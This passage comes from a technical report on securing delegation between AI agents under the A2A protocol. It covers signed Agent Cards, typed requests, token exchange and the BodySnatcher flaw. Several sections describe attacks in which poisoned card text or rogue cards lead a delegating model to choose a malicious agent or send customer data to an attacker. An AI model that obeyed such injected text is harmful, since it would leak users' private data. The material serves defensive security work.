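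That argument is convincing for random errors, but less so for ambiguous requests. If the employee writes "refund the damaged item" and the order contains two mugs, the agent and the payment service may each take it to mean both mugs, especially if they use similar models. If that reading is wrong, the service will still accept the agent's call because its rule contains the same mistake. PAuth assumes an unambiguous task and suggests that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

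Injected text in an email doesn't reach the translating model, which has no access to outside data. An attacker could still influence the model indirectly through tool descriptions, which it reads from every connected server. None of the 634 malicious calls in the tests used a hostile description. A second indirect route opens when an agent rewrites a vague task before submitting it, for example by replacing "the third address in my contacts file" with an actual address. If the file contains an attacker's address there, the rewritten task contains it too. PAuth highlights the change and relies on the user to notice.

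The experiments used one agent calling several servers, with no delegation between agents. The design should still suit delegation, because the payment service works from the employee's signed words, however many agents have since rephrased them. However, every server involved receives the full text of the task, which may be more than a customer wants a payment company to know.

### Comparing each step with the original request

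Some tasks don't specify their steps in advance. An employee might ask an agent to find out why a customer is unhappy and put it right. No server could derive an exact call from that, but software could still ask whether each delegated step is consistent with the request. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, built such a check for US government agencies. A central service has to approve every delegation, and it compares the description of the step with the original request in three stages:

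1. A keyword filter rejects descriptions that contain words such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small inference model judges whether one text contradicts another. The first text would be, "An AI agent is authorized to refund 40 dollars on order 1182. The agent performs only tasks that support this goal." The second would be, "The agent is now performing: export the customer list."
3. If the model finds a contradiction, but the description contains a word typical of harmless work, such as "verify" or "generate", and none of the forbidden words, the service overrides the model and lets the step through.

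The third stage exists because the model tends to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction. It also seems easy to exploit. For example, the request "Generate the customer list and verify that it is complete" contains two of the harmless words, so a contradiction finding wouldn't block it unless another of its words is on the forbidden list.

With a standard inference model, the check caught 1.7% of malicious steps. After Patil trained the model on 190 examples of government delegations, the check caught 88.3% of malicious steps in cross-validation, which tests each example on a model that wasn't trained on it. The trained model also flagged 12.3% of legitimate steps, though the override stage let these through. When the attacker paraphrased carefully, the check caught only 3 of 23 malicious steps (about 13%).

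The complete system performed far better, stopping all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and none of the 366 legitimate requests. Two of its other checks were enough to stop every attack without the intent check. A list of the API calls each agent may make stopped 86.7% of the attacks, and a check on the types of output an agent may return stopped the rest. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges that some part of the system could catch each kind of attack in the benchmark.

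The paper gives two different figures for the intent check on this benchmark. A results table lists 88.3% for the trained version, but the text reports that the check caught 20 of the 150 attacks, or 13.3%. No whole number out of 150 equals 88.3%, so the table probably repeats the cross-validation figure.

An injected "approve this request" should have no special effect on the service's model, which only compares two sentences and doesn't treat text as instructions. Patil therefore describes the service as immune to prompt injection, but an attacker who controls the support agent writes one of those sentences, and the paraphrasing test shows how much that helps. The list of permitted calls has to stop any harmful step the check misses. If the check rejects a legitimate step, the receiving agent never gets permission to start.

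Better models won't remove all of these errors, because some descriptions fit both a good and a bad purpose. Patil gives eight examples, including "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean helping charities reach veterans or selling their details to insurers. The keyword filter flagged none of the eight, and the trained model cleared at least six. In the shop, whether "prepare a list of customers with damaged parcels" is acceptable depends on who will receive the list, which isn't in the request.

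### Requests with typed fields

The alternative is to stop interpreting prose at the point of the check. A2A already allows this, because the content of a message can be structured data instead of text. The billing agent's owner could publish a form and refuse refund requests in any other format:

```
data:
    action:    refund          # one of a fixed set of values
    order:     1182            # a whole number
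    amount:    40.00           # a positive number
    currency:  USD             # one of a fixed set of values
```

Ordinary code can compare the values in a typed request with the allowlist. Hagverdiyev used typed requests this way, and no part of that system inferred a scope from the wording of the task. South and colleagues add that people can audit structured permissions and track changes to them more easily than they can with instructions in a prompt.

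A form also limits what an injected instruction can ask for. A message in prose can request a refund and then add, "and send the customer list to this address." A refund form has no field for the second request. A model still fills in the form, so a wrong amount can get through if it is below the limit. A free-text field such as "reason" would let the attacker's sentences reach the billing agent's model, so the agent's software should store that field for the records without showing it to the model.

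However, the form covers only the requests its designer expected. Suppose one of three mugs arrived broken, the customer's card has expired, and the employee wants to refund a fair share as store credit. A person in the billing department would understand this request, but the form would need fields for the item, the share and the payment method. If the billing agent belongs to another company, both companies would have to agree on those fields. If every request fit a form, the shop could replace the billing agent with an ordinary function and have one fewer model to defend.

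The shop can choose the required format based on what a request could do. The billing agent could accept plain-language questions about the order on the open ticket and answer them with tools that can only read that order. Any request that could move money or disclose other customers' data would need the form. When a request doesn't fit the required format, a model can fill in the form from the employee's sentence, and the employee can correct it before the software checks it. For the broken mug, a person in billing would have to handle the request until someone adds the missing fields.

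## How does the delegating agent know which agent will receive the task?

A refund form protects the shop only if it reaches the real billing agent. Suppose the billing agent belongs to another company, and an impostor takes its place. The support agent would send the impostor the order number and the customer's details. The impostor could then claim to have issued the refund, and the employee would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

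In A2A, the support agent looks up where to send the task in the billing agent's Agent Card, so anyone who can change or replace the card can redirect the task.

### What an Agent Card contains

Agent Cards are written in JSON, a text format for structured data. Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields, eight of which every card must have. A card for the billing agent might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Billing Agent",
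  "description": "Issues refunds on customer orders.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
      "url": "https://billing.example.com/a2a/v1",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] },
  "defaultInputModes":  ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
      "id": "issue-refund",
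      "name": "Issue refund",
      "description": "Refunds an order to the card that paid for it.",
      "tags": ["refund"] }],
  "signatures": [ ... ]
}
```

Optional fields name the company behind the agent and list the ways a caller can authenticate. The company name is ordinary text, so a publisher can write any name there.

The software around the delegating agent, which A2A calls the client, typically uses the card as follows:

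1. It gets the card from a fixed path on the agent's domain, from a registry, or from a developer's configuration.
2. If several agents are available, it gives the text of their cards to the model, which chooses one.
3. It takes the first address on the chosen card that uses a transport it supports, and sends the task there.

An attacker can interfere at the first step by publishing a forged card on a misspelled version of the real domain, as *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for the misspelled domain. Besides the agent's address, a card can specify where a caller should get its access token, so a client that follows a forged card might send its credentials to the attacker.

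### Signing and verifying a card

A digital signature lets a client detect changes to a card. The publisher computes the signature from the card with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the publisher signs a card in four steps:

1. Remove the `signatures` field, along with certain fields that hold only default values.
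2. Put the rest in canonical form, with the field names in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Two programs can write the same card in different ways, but a signature covers the exact text.
3. Write a header with the signing algorithm and the ID of the key. The header can also contain a web address, called `jku`, where clients can get the public key.
4. Sign the header and the canonical card together, and add the result to the card.

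The client then does the following:

1. Take a signature from the card.
2. Get the public key, either from its own store or from the `jku` address.
3. Remove the same fields as the publisher did, and put the rest in canonical form.
4. Check the signature against the result.
5. Decide whether to trust the signer with this task.

The first three steps can fail for harmless reasons. For example, the client must remove the empty `extensions` list from the billing agent's card but keep `"streaming": false`, which the publisher set explicitly. A client that keeps the empty list will produce a different text and reject a genuine card.

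The choice of key is more dangerous because the `jku` address comes from the card. An attacker can sign a forged card with a new key, put the matching public key on a server and name that server in the header, and the signature will be valid. A client should therefore use keys it has already stored, or fetch keys only from addresses it has already approved.

The specification's verification procedure ends with the signature check. The last step is a matter of policy, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) recommends treating it as a separate decision.

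If the card passes, the client connects to the address on it and checks that the server's certificate matches that address. Because the publisher signed the address, this check links the server to the publisher. The client should also refuse redirects to a different domain, since the publisher didn't sign that address.

### What to do with an unsigned card

A2A makes both signing and verification optional, but the specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Ghumare warns that a client relying on an unverified card is using a URL that a stranger chose.

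AG2's *Card Signing* describes a working implementation. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and it neither signs nor verifies cards unless the developer asks it to. In outline, the support agent's developer would turn on verification like this:

```
def find_key(kid, jku):
    return approved_keys[kid]        # ignores the address on the card

verifier = create_signature_verifier(find_key, ["ES256"])

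config = A2AConfig(
    card_url = "https://billing.example.com",
    card_signature_verifier = verifier,
)
```

The list containing `ES256` restricts the signing algorithms. Without it, the card could specify the algorithm, and an attacker might pick one that the client handles incorrectly. If the key's ID isn't in `approved_keys`, the lookup causes an error, which AG2 treats as a rejection.

Once the developer sets a verifier, AG2 also rejects every unsigned card. If it accepted them, an attacker could change the address on a card and delete the signature. A client that expects a signed card should therefore treat a missing signature as an invalid one.

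If a partner doesn't sign its card, the shop's developer can confirm the billing agent's address with the company another way, such as through the contract, and write it into the configuration. The client would then ignore any other address on the card. It shouldn't accept unsigned cards automatically, except perhaps for an agent that receives no private data and whose answers don't matter much.

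AG2 verifies the card it downloads, cards from a registry or a file on disk, and the extended card, a fuller version that some agents give to callers who have logged in. If AG2 didn't check the extended card, it could replace the verified card and supply a new address.

To change keys without interrupting service, a publisher can sign the card with both the old and the new key. AG2 accepts the card if either signature is valid. Once the change is complete, the shop has to delete the old key from its key store. Otherwise, a thief who has the old private key can still sign cards that the shop will accept.

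AG2 gives the same error message for an altered card, a wrong key and a forbidden algorithm, so the developer may need to investigate the cause. It advises against retrying, because that won't fix a forged or misconfigured card.

### Two attacks that a signature may not stop

A valid signature is evidence that nobody has altered the card since the publisher signed it. If the client already knows whose key it is, the signature is also evidence of which organization published the card. It isn't evidence that the agent is competent or honest, because a publisher can sign a false description.

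A false description can lead a delegating agent to choose the wrong agent. In a test described in *Agent In the Middle*, from the security company LevelBlue, a consultant from the company's SpiderLabs team set up a delegating agent and four dummy agents, one of which converted currencies. A rogue agent's card contained a claim that the agent was good at everything and a request to choose it every time. When the consultant asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the model's output identified the currency agent as the most appropriate, but the model then chose the rogue agent.

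The demonstration covers one question to one unnamed model, so it doesn't show how often the attack works. It also assumes the attacker has already taken over one of the agents. A signature would help if the publisher signed cards on a separate machine, because the attacker couldn't sign the new description. If the agent's own server can sign cards, the attacker can too. Storing the key in a separate key service prevents theft, but doesn't help if that service signs any card the server sends.

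In March 2026, Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* described a more direct attack. Its researchers simulated a delegating agent that booked hotels through a remote agent. The remote agent's card had instructions hidden in its description. The attack went as follows:

1. The delegating agent downloaded and stored the card before any customer made a request.
2. A customer asked for a booking and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details.
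3. The delegating agent's software gave the model the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools. One tool could send data to any web address.
4. The model followed the hidden instructions and sent the customer's details to the attacker's server.
5. It then delegated the booking to the hotel agent as usual.

The booking continued normally, so the customer would have had little reason to suspect anything. A valid signature wouldn't have helped unless the client rejected the malicious agent's owner as a signer, since that owner wrote the card and could have signed it. An allowlist of recipients on the tool that sent the data would also have stopped the theft, even after the model had followed the instructions.

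Keysight gives no success rate. It sells a testing product that includes this attack, and LevelBlue sells security services. Both attacks are plausible because they rely on the same weakness as other prompt injections, but neither demonstration is strong evidence of how current models would respond.

Card text can influence the choice of agent without containing any instructions, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would not catch it. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 requests to book plane tickets and a choice of nearly identical agents. The models chose the agent with the shorter name about 97% of the time. They chose an agent about 90% of the time when its description was repeated three times, and about 98% of the time when its description was more positive. These are old models,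 and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

### How well software can screen cards

Few suspicious cards are in circulation so far, partly because there are few cards at all. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people judged the text of each card and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The marketing text on one cryptocurrency agent's card was otherwise ordinary but included a statement that the agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain questions.

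The researchers also built a screening system. It checks that a card has the required fields, uses fixed rules to detect features such as invisible characters, and asks a language model whether the content is trustworthy. To test the language models, they took 60 benign cards and made ten manipulated versions of each, using hidden instructions, exaggerated claims, misleading skills and other tricks. The table shows results for four of the nine models they tested.

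| Model | Manipulated cards caught | Benign originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% |

Most models detected hidden instructions more reliably than exaggeration. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every card with hidden instructions but only 75% of the cards that exaggerated to improve the agent's ranking. GPT-5.5 caught every card of both kinds.

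The results were worse on the 310 real cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, along with 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also almost half of the benign cards. These false alarms would be a nuisance if a client screened each card just before a call, but less of a problem if a person reviewed the alarms once, before the shop approved an agent.

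The language model reads only the first 6 kilobytes of the selected fields, which covers the whole text for more than 95% of the real cards. An attacker could put the harmful text after that point, but a client can prevent this by rejecting longer cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured only whether the screening caught manipulated cards, not whether those cards would have fooled a delegating agent.

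### Approving agents in advance

The shop can keep a fixed registry of approved agents and let its support agent delegate only to those, so the support agent doesn't need to search the internet for a billing agent. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) recommends this kind of allowlist, with strict checks before an agent joins, to guard against rogue agents that register themselves.

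A2A has no standard registry, so the shop has to build or buy its own. A public directory can help a developer find candidates, but it can't replace that registry, because someone still has to decide whether to use them. A2A Registry, a community directory, accepts any live agent with a valid card, and the owner can register it with a single request.

The contact list from the refund allowlist already permits the support agent to delegate to `billing_agent`. The registry records which remote agent that name refers to:

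```
billing_agent:
    card_url:      https://billing.example.com/.well-known/agent-card.json
    signing_key:   billing-2026
    address:       https://billing.example.com/a2a/v1
    card_hash:     9f2c41...
    skills:        [issue-refund]
```

The shop should test the agent with a few refunds on dummy orders before approving it, since neither the card nor its signature shows that the agent works. The shop also has to prevent its own agents from changing the registry, for the same reason it prevents them from changing the allowlist.

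With this approach, the support agent can't use a new agent as soon as it appears, which is part of what A2A offers. That limitation matters little for refunds but more for a travel agent that compares hundreds of hotels. The travel agent might accept price quotes from unapproved agents but send payments and customer details only to approved ones.

### Pinning a card and re-checking it

Pinning means storing a value at approval and later refusing anything that doesn't match it. The shop can pin the publisher's key, the card's contents or both.

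If the shop pins only the key, the billing company can update its card without waiting for the shop. But the shop will then accept anything the company signs, including a description that an attacker has changed on a compromised server. The shop may also accept an old card, such as one with an abandoned address, if someone serves it again, because the signature's header doesn't have to contain a date.

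Pinning the card's contents prevents both problems. The client computes a hash of the card, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and compares it with the stored hash. It should compute the hash from the card's canonical form without the signatures, so that a new signature alone doesn't trigger a review.

The version number on the card is a weaker pin, because the publisher can change the text without changing the number. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, publishers should treat a change to an agent's skill IDs, addresses or capabilities as breaking and raise the version number. That list doesn't include the description, which is where both vendors' attacks put their text.

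A2A servers can attach a tag to the card so that clients can check whether it has changed before downloading it again. This saves traffic, but the server chooses the tag and may derive it from the version number. The client should download the full card from time to time and compute the hash itself.

When the hash changes, the client's response can depend on which field changed. If only the description is different, the client can keep using the approved copy while a person reviews the new one. If the address, key or form of authentication has changed, the client should stop sending refunds until someone has confirmed the change with the billing company. The company can also replace the model behind its agent without changing the card, so the shop still has to check the agent's replies.

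### Keeping card text away from the model

Both vendors' attacks depended on the delegating agent's model reading the card. Adding an outside agent's card text to the delegating agent's instructions is a backdoor, according to Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All*.

With a fixed registry, the support agent's model doesn't need to read the billing agent's card. The shop's developer writes a description of `ask_billing`, and the model reads only that. When the model calls the function, ordinary code looks up the billing agent's address in the registry, so any instructions in the card never reach the model.

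If there are too many agents for this, the shop can have one model do nothing but choose the agent. That model reads the cards and a short summary of the task, has no access to tools or customer details, and can only return the name of an approved agent. This prevents a hidden instruction from using the model to steal customer data. A hidden instruction or a flattering description can still influence which agent the model chooses. The shop can reduce that effect by rewriting all the descriptions in the same plain style and at about the same length.

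### Verifying a publisher from another company

The shop needs a reliable way to get the billing company's key. If the billing company is its only partner, the two can exchange keys when they sign the contract. This becomes tedious if the shop works with dozens of companies that each run several agents.

AGNTCY offers an alternative called the Agent Badge. It is a verifiable credential, a signed statement in a standard format that an issuer makes about someone or something. For the billing agent, it would work like this:

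1. The billing company registers the agent with the identity provider it already uses for its staff, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. AGNTCY's service derives an identifier for the agent from this registration.
2. The service links the identifier to a record that contains the public keys needed to check the agent's credentials.
3. The issuer signs a badge containing the agent's full Agent Card and publishes it on an identity node, a server that other companies can consult.
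4. The shop's client looks up the identifier, gets the keys and verifies the badge.

The shop can do this without any earlier contact with the billing company. The badge then shows who issued it, but AGNTCY points out that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. An organization can issue its own identity without an outside provider, so an attacker could have a valid badge. The badge also contains the card word for word, including any exaggerated or malicious description.

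The shop therefore needs a list of approved issuers. Once the billing company's issuer is on it, the shop can verify that company's other agents without exchanging a new key for each one. The first entry still has to come from a source the shop already trusts, such as the contract, not from the card or badge that the shop is trying to verify.

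## How does the receiving agent know who is asking, and for whom?

The billing agent has the same problem in reverse. Its address is on its public Agent Card, so anyone can send it a refund request. An impostor could ask for 40 dollars on order 1182 and write "from the support agent" in the message. That name doesn't prove who sent the request, because anyone can type it. An employee number or email address doesn't prove it either, because other people know those too.

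If both agents run in one program, the framework starts the billing agent, so the developer's code already has the caller's identity. Over a network, the caller has to send a credential with its message, usually in a web request header. The billing agent's server should check the credential before passing the message to the model, because an attacker might get the model to accept an invalid one.

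### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | What it proves | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | The caller knows the secret | Pose as the caller until someone changes the secret |
| Bearer token | The caller has a token from an issuer the receiver trusts | Use the token within its scope until it expires |
| Key-bound token | The caller also has the matching private key | Nothing, without the key |
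| Workload certificate | The caller is a particular program, and has the matching private key | Nothing, without the key |

A shared secret, such as an API key or password, is the easiest credential to set up. It usually has no expiry date or limits of its own, and both sides have to protect it.

A bearer token is safer because an authorization server issues it for a limited time and purpose. But whoever has the token can use it, and every service that the support agent calls receives a copy. A malicious parcel-tracking service could send its copy to the billing agent and ask for a refund. The token can name its intended receiver to prevent this, but *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports that many companies have found such restrictions too cumbersome.

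DPoP is a standard for binding a token to a key, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. For the refund, it works like this:

1. The support agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it sends the public key and proves that it has the private one.
2. The server binds the token to the public key, for example by including the key's fingerprint in the token.
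3. For each request, the software signs a new proof with the private key. The proof covers the type of web request, the address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token.
4. The billing agent's server checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and address.

A thief who copies both the token and a proof can send them to the same address again while the proof is still recent. The server can prevent this by remembering the IDs of recent proofs and refusing duplicates. The proof doesn't cover the body of the message, so if the server accepts it twice, the thief could attach it to a refund request for 900 dollars instead of 40.

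A person or program that controls the support agent's computer can also sign proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work to get around the bank's audit controls. The server can block these proofs by requiring every proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently sent.

A workload certificate identifies a running program. SPIFFE is a framework for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks a program on the infrastructure where it runs, then issues it a short-lived certificate, which SPIRE replaces automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent secret. The support agent and the billing agent can use these certificates to authenticate each other when they connect. This ties the caller's identity to the whole encrypted connection, including the message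 body.

This approach depends on control of the infrastructure, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The billing company can't inspect the shop's servers, so it would have to rely on the shop's own checks. The certificate also doesn't name the employee who wants the refund.

The shop can use a certificate for the connection and a key-bound token for the employee's authority. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, already requires tokens that only their rightful sender can use, enforced through either DPoP or certificates.

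### The agent's account or the user's

The billing agent needs to know which agent is calling and which employee it is acting for. South treats these as separate problems. The calling agent's software has to prove that it is genuine, while the employee has to log in and delegate specific permissions to the agent.

Google describes two ways for a tool in ADK to identify itself to an outside system. One is agent-auth, in which the tool uses the agent's own account. An administrator gives that account fixed permissions, so an agent with a read-only account can't change anything, whatever its model outputs. Google considers this appropriate when all the agent's users have the same level of access.

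If the shop's billing agent pays refunds from its own account, the payment service can't distinguish a trainee with no authority to grant refunds from a supervisor. The trainee could then get the agent to pay an unauthorized refund, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. The payment service also logs every refund under the agent's name, so the developer has to record separately who asked for it.

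With user-auth, the tool uses the logged-in user's OAuth token and the outside system applies that user's permissions, so the trainee's request fails. But if the user has broad permissions, the agent may get far more authority than its task needs. In AppOmni's help-desk attack on ServiceNow, the record-management agent could open the confidential ticket because it ran with an administrator's rights.

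If the token names only the user, the payment service also can't distinguish the employee from an agent acting for them. So it can't set a lower payment limit for agents, and an investigator can't tell from its logs which agent made a bad payment.

ADK lets tools in the same agent use different accounts. The support agent could check delivery times under its own account and use the employee's account for anything that depends on the employee's authority. For refunds, the billing agent should check that the employee may grant the refund and that the support agent may request it, so the billing agent needs a credential that names both.

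### Putting both identities in one token

OAuth has a standard way to create such a credential, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in RFC 8693. They distinguish impersonation, in which the receiver can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. For the refund, the exchange works as follows:

1. The employee logs in to the help desk, and the help-desk software receives a token for that employee.
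2. The support agent's software sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`. It sends the agent's own token as the `actor_token`, names the billing agent as the receiver and asks for the refund scope.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can name the permitted agent in a field called `may_act`.
4. The server issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the support agent as the acting party.

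The main part of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud":   "https://billing.example.com",
  "exp":   1796472300,
  "sub":   "employee-27",
  "act":   { "sub": "support_agent" },
  "scope": "refund",
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "0ZcOCO..." }
}
```

The `cnf` field contains the fingerprint of the support agent's public key. The billing agent's server verifies the issuer's signature on the token, and then checks six fields:

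| Field | What the server checks |
|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's authorization server issued the token, and the signature matches a key the billing company has stored for it |
| Audience (`aud`) | The token is for the billing agent |
| Expiry (`exp`) | The token is still valid |
| Subject (`sub`) | The employee may grant refunds and hasn't reached the cap on their total |
| Acting party (`act`) | The support agent is on the contact list |
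| Scope (`scope`) | The token covers refunds |

The subject also lets the payment service add up the twelve 90-dollar refunds for `employee-27`, even if the requests come from different conversations or agents. The billing company doesn't need the employee's real name for this, and Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information in tokens as possible.

The server should reject a token with no `act` field. If the support agent's software omits the actor token, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token, which names the employee alone. Even if the software sends an actor token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the issued token names both the employee and the support agent.

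The standard also doesn't require the authorization server to authenticate the software that requests an exchange. If the server skips this step, a thief with the employee's token can exchange it for tokens to other services. The shop should therefore require authentication. It should also request a separate token for each receiver, because naming several receivers and several scopes in one request means requesting every scope at every receiver.

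The new token doesn't automatically stop working if the shop cancels the employee's original token. A lifetime of a few minutes limits that problem.

### Running the impostor through the checks

An impostor with no token fails the first check. If it wrote its own token and signed it with a new key, the signature wouldn't match any key the billing company has stored for the shop.

A stolen token works only if every field is correct. One that the support agent uses to look up orders has the wrong audience for the billing agent. An impostor that takes over another of the shop's agents, such as one that writes product descriptions, may get a genuine token for the billing agent, but the acting party named in it isn't on the contact list. A refund token from yesterday's logs has expired.

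An impostor is dangerous if it has a current refund token that the authorization server issued to the support agent. If it is a bearer token, all six fields are correct and the billing agent pays the refund. If the token is bound to a key, the impostor also needs a new proof, which it can't sign without the support agent's private key.

A request can pass these checks and still be unacceptable. The scope `refund` covers a refund of 900 dollars as well as one of 40, so the server still has to apply the refund allowlist. The authorization server could also put the order and the maximum amount in the token, using the structured field that Lodderstedt and colleagues added to OAuth.

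### BodySnatcher

In January 2026, AppOmni disclosed BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), a flaw in ServiceNow's platform that let an outsider act as any user without logging in. Costello, who had demonstrated the help-desk attack, also found this flaw.

ServiceNow has a connection through which outside programs, such as chat apps, can send messages to its chatbot. The company extended it so that AI agents on other systems could reach ServiceNow's agents. The new version had two weaknesses:

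- Outside agents authenticated with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could contact any customer's system where the connection was active.
- The system then matched the caller to a user account by email address alone. An outsider who supplied an administrator's address could act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

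ServiceNow's product included an example agent that could create records in any table. In AppOmni's test, an outsider used it to create a new account with full administrator rights. This worked as long as the agent was active, even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel. Without AI agents, the outsider could have done little more than send support staff a message under a colleague's name.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but accepted the answer from the same unverified conversation, so the outsider could approve the change without seeing the question. South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication for such approvals. It sends the question to the user's own device, so the real administrator would have received it.

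ServiceNow required a login on the interface it built for outside agents, but the older chatbot interface led to the same agents without one. A company therefore has to check callers on every route to an agent, or at a point that all the routes pass through.

The official record at MITRE (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. AppOmni lists these versions:

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
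|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

MITRE's record starts the affected range for Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26 instead. AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, while customers who run their own had to install the fixed versions.

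There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in an entry dated January 14, 2026, but that was only two days after the record became public. AppOmni's article includes working requests, so any system still running an old version is at risk.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but the attack didn't have to trick a model. The error was in the ordinary code that identified the user, and the agent followed instructions from an account authorized to give them. An attacker could use the agent to exploit that error and take control of the whole system.

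AppOmni recommends requiring a second login factor before linking an outside caller to an account. It warns that the script that links accounts must also run the check, so changing the setting alone isn't enough. It also recommends switching off agents that nobody uses.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Token Exchange and DPoP are published standards, so the shop can use them now. South found in October 2025 that OAuth works well when an agent and its tools belong to one organization and the user is present. It works less well when agents work across companies, keep running for hours after the user has left, or act for several users at once.

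Registration is one difficulty between companies. The billing company's authorization server has to identify the support agent's software before it can issue the agent a token. Someone can register the agent by hand and exchange a secret, but has to repeat this for every agent and every partner. Software can also register itself, but South warns that open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients that nobody can trace to a responsible company.

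A third way is to use client ID metadata documents. The support agent uses a web address on the shop's domain as its ID. The billing company's server downloads the document from that address and uses the agent's public key in it to authenticate the agent. An impostor can't publish a document on the shop's domain but can publish one on its own, so the billing company still has to decide which domains to trust.

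In August 2026, AGNTCY reported that this method was still an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. MCP's July 2026 revision already recommends the method for software that has not registered beforehand, and deprecates automatic registration.

According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), companies also lack a consistent way to record that an agent is acting for a user. South notes that the agent's name may appear in `act` or in another field, `azp`. If the shop uses one and the billing company checks the other, the billing company could reject a genuine request, or accept one without checking the agent. McGuinness's draft proposes common rules, but it is an individual proposal, and the April version was set to expire on November 1, 2026.

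Another IETF draft, on transaction tokens, covers how to carry information about a chain of calls within one organization. A2A has no standard credential tied to a particular task. AGNTCY has published an example token that combines a user, an agent, a key and a task ID, but as of August its identity service didn't issue such tokens.

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, using commercial products. The initial project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't solve the billing company's problem with unknown callers.

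The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November 10 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still described the project as planned. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on agent identity, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

NIST's work on tokens in general is further along. In September, it finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

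### When a genuine agent follows injected text

A credential identifies a program or an account, but it doesn't show whether the model inside it is following its user's instructions or an attacker's. When instructions injected into an email make the support agent ask for the customer list, the surrounding software attaches a genuine token and signs a genuine proof, as it does for every call. The billing agent can refuse because the token's scope doesn't cover the export, but it can't tell from the token that an attacker prompted the request.

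Fett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for ordinary software. An attacker who can run code inside the client can get requests signed without copying the private key. Prompt injection can have much the same effect without malicious code.

Similarly, the employee's name in the token shows that the support agent is allowed to act for the employee, not that the employee asked for this refund. The signed task in Sharma and colleagues' system is better evidence that the employee asked for it.

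South suggests adding the model's name and version to an agent's identity so that a receiver can set stricter limits for some agents. This could help the billing company keep out a model with known weaknesses, but it wouldn't show whether a strong model had just read a malicious email.

Developers can at least keep credentials out of the text the model reads. If the support agent's token is in its prompt, an injected instruction could make the model paste the token into an email. The surrounding software should store the token and attach it only after the model has written the call.

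## How do the limits hold when the task is passed on again?

So far the billing agent has issued every refund itself, because the shop's allowlist set the delegation depth to 0. Suppose the billing company moves payment access from the billing agent to a separate payments agent. The employee asks the support agent for 40 dollars on order 1182, the support agent asks the billing agent, and the billing agent asks the payments agent to move the money. The shop raises the depth to 1 to permit this. The employee's 100-dollar limit must then still apply when the billing agent passes the task to the payments agent, a step that involves neither the employee nor the shop's software.

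### A list of names doesn't limit anything

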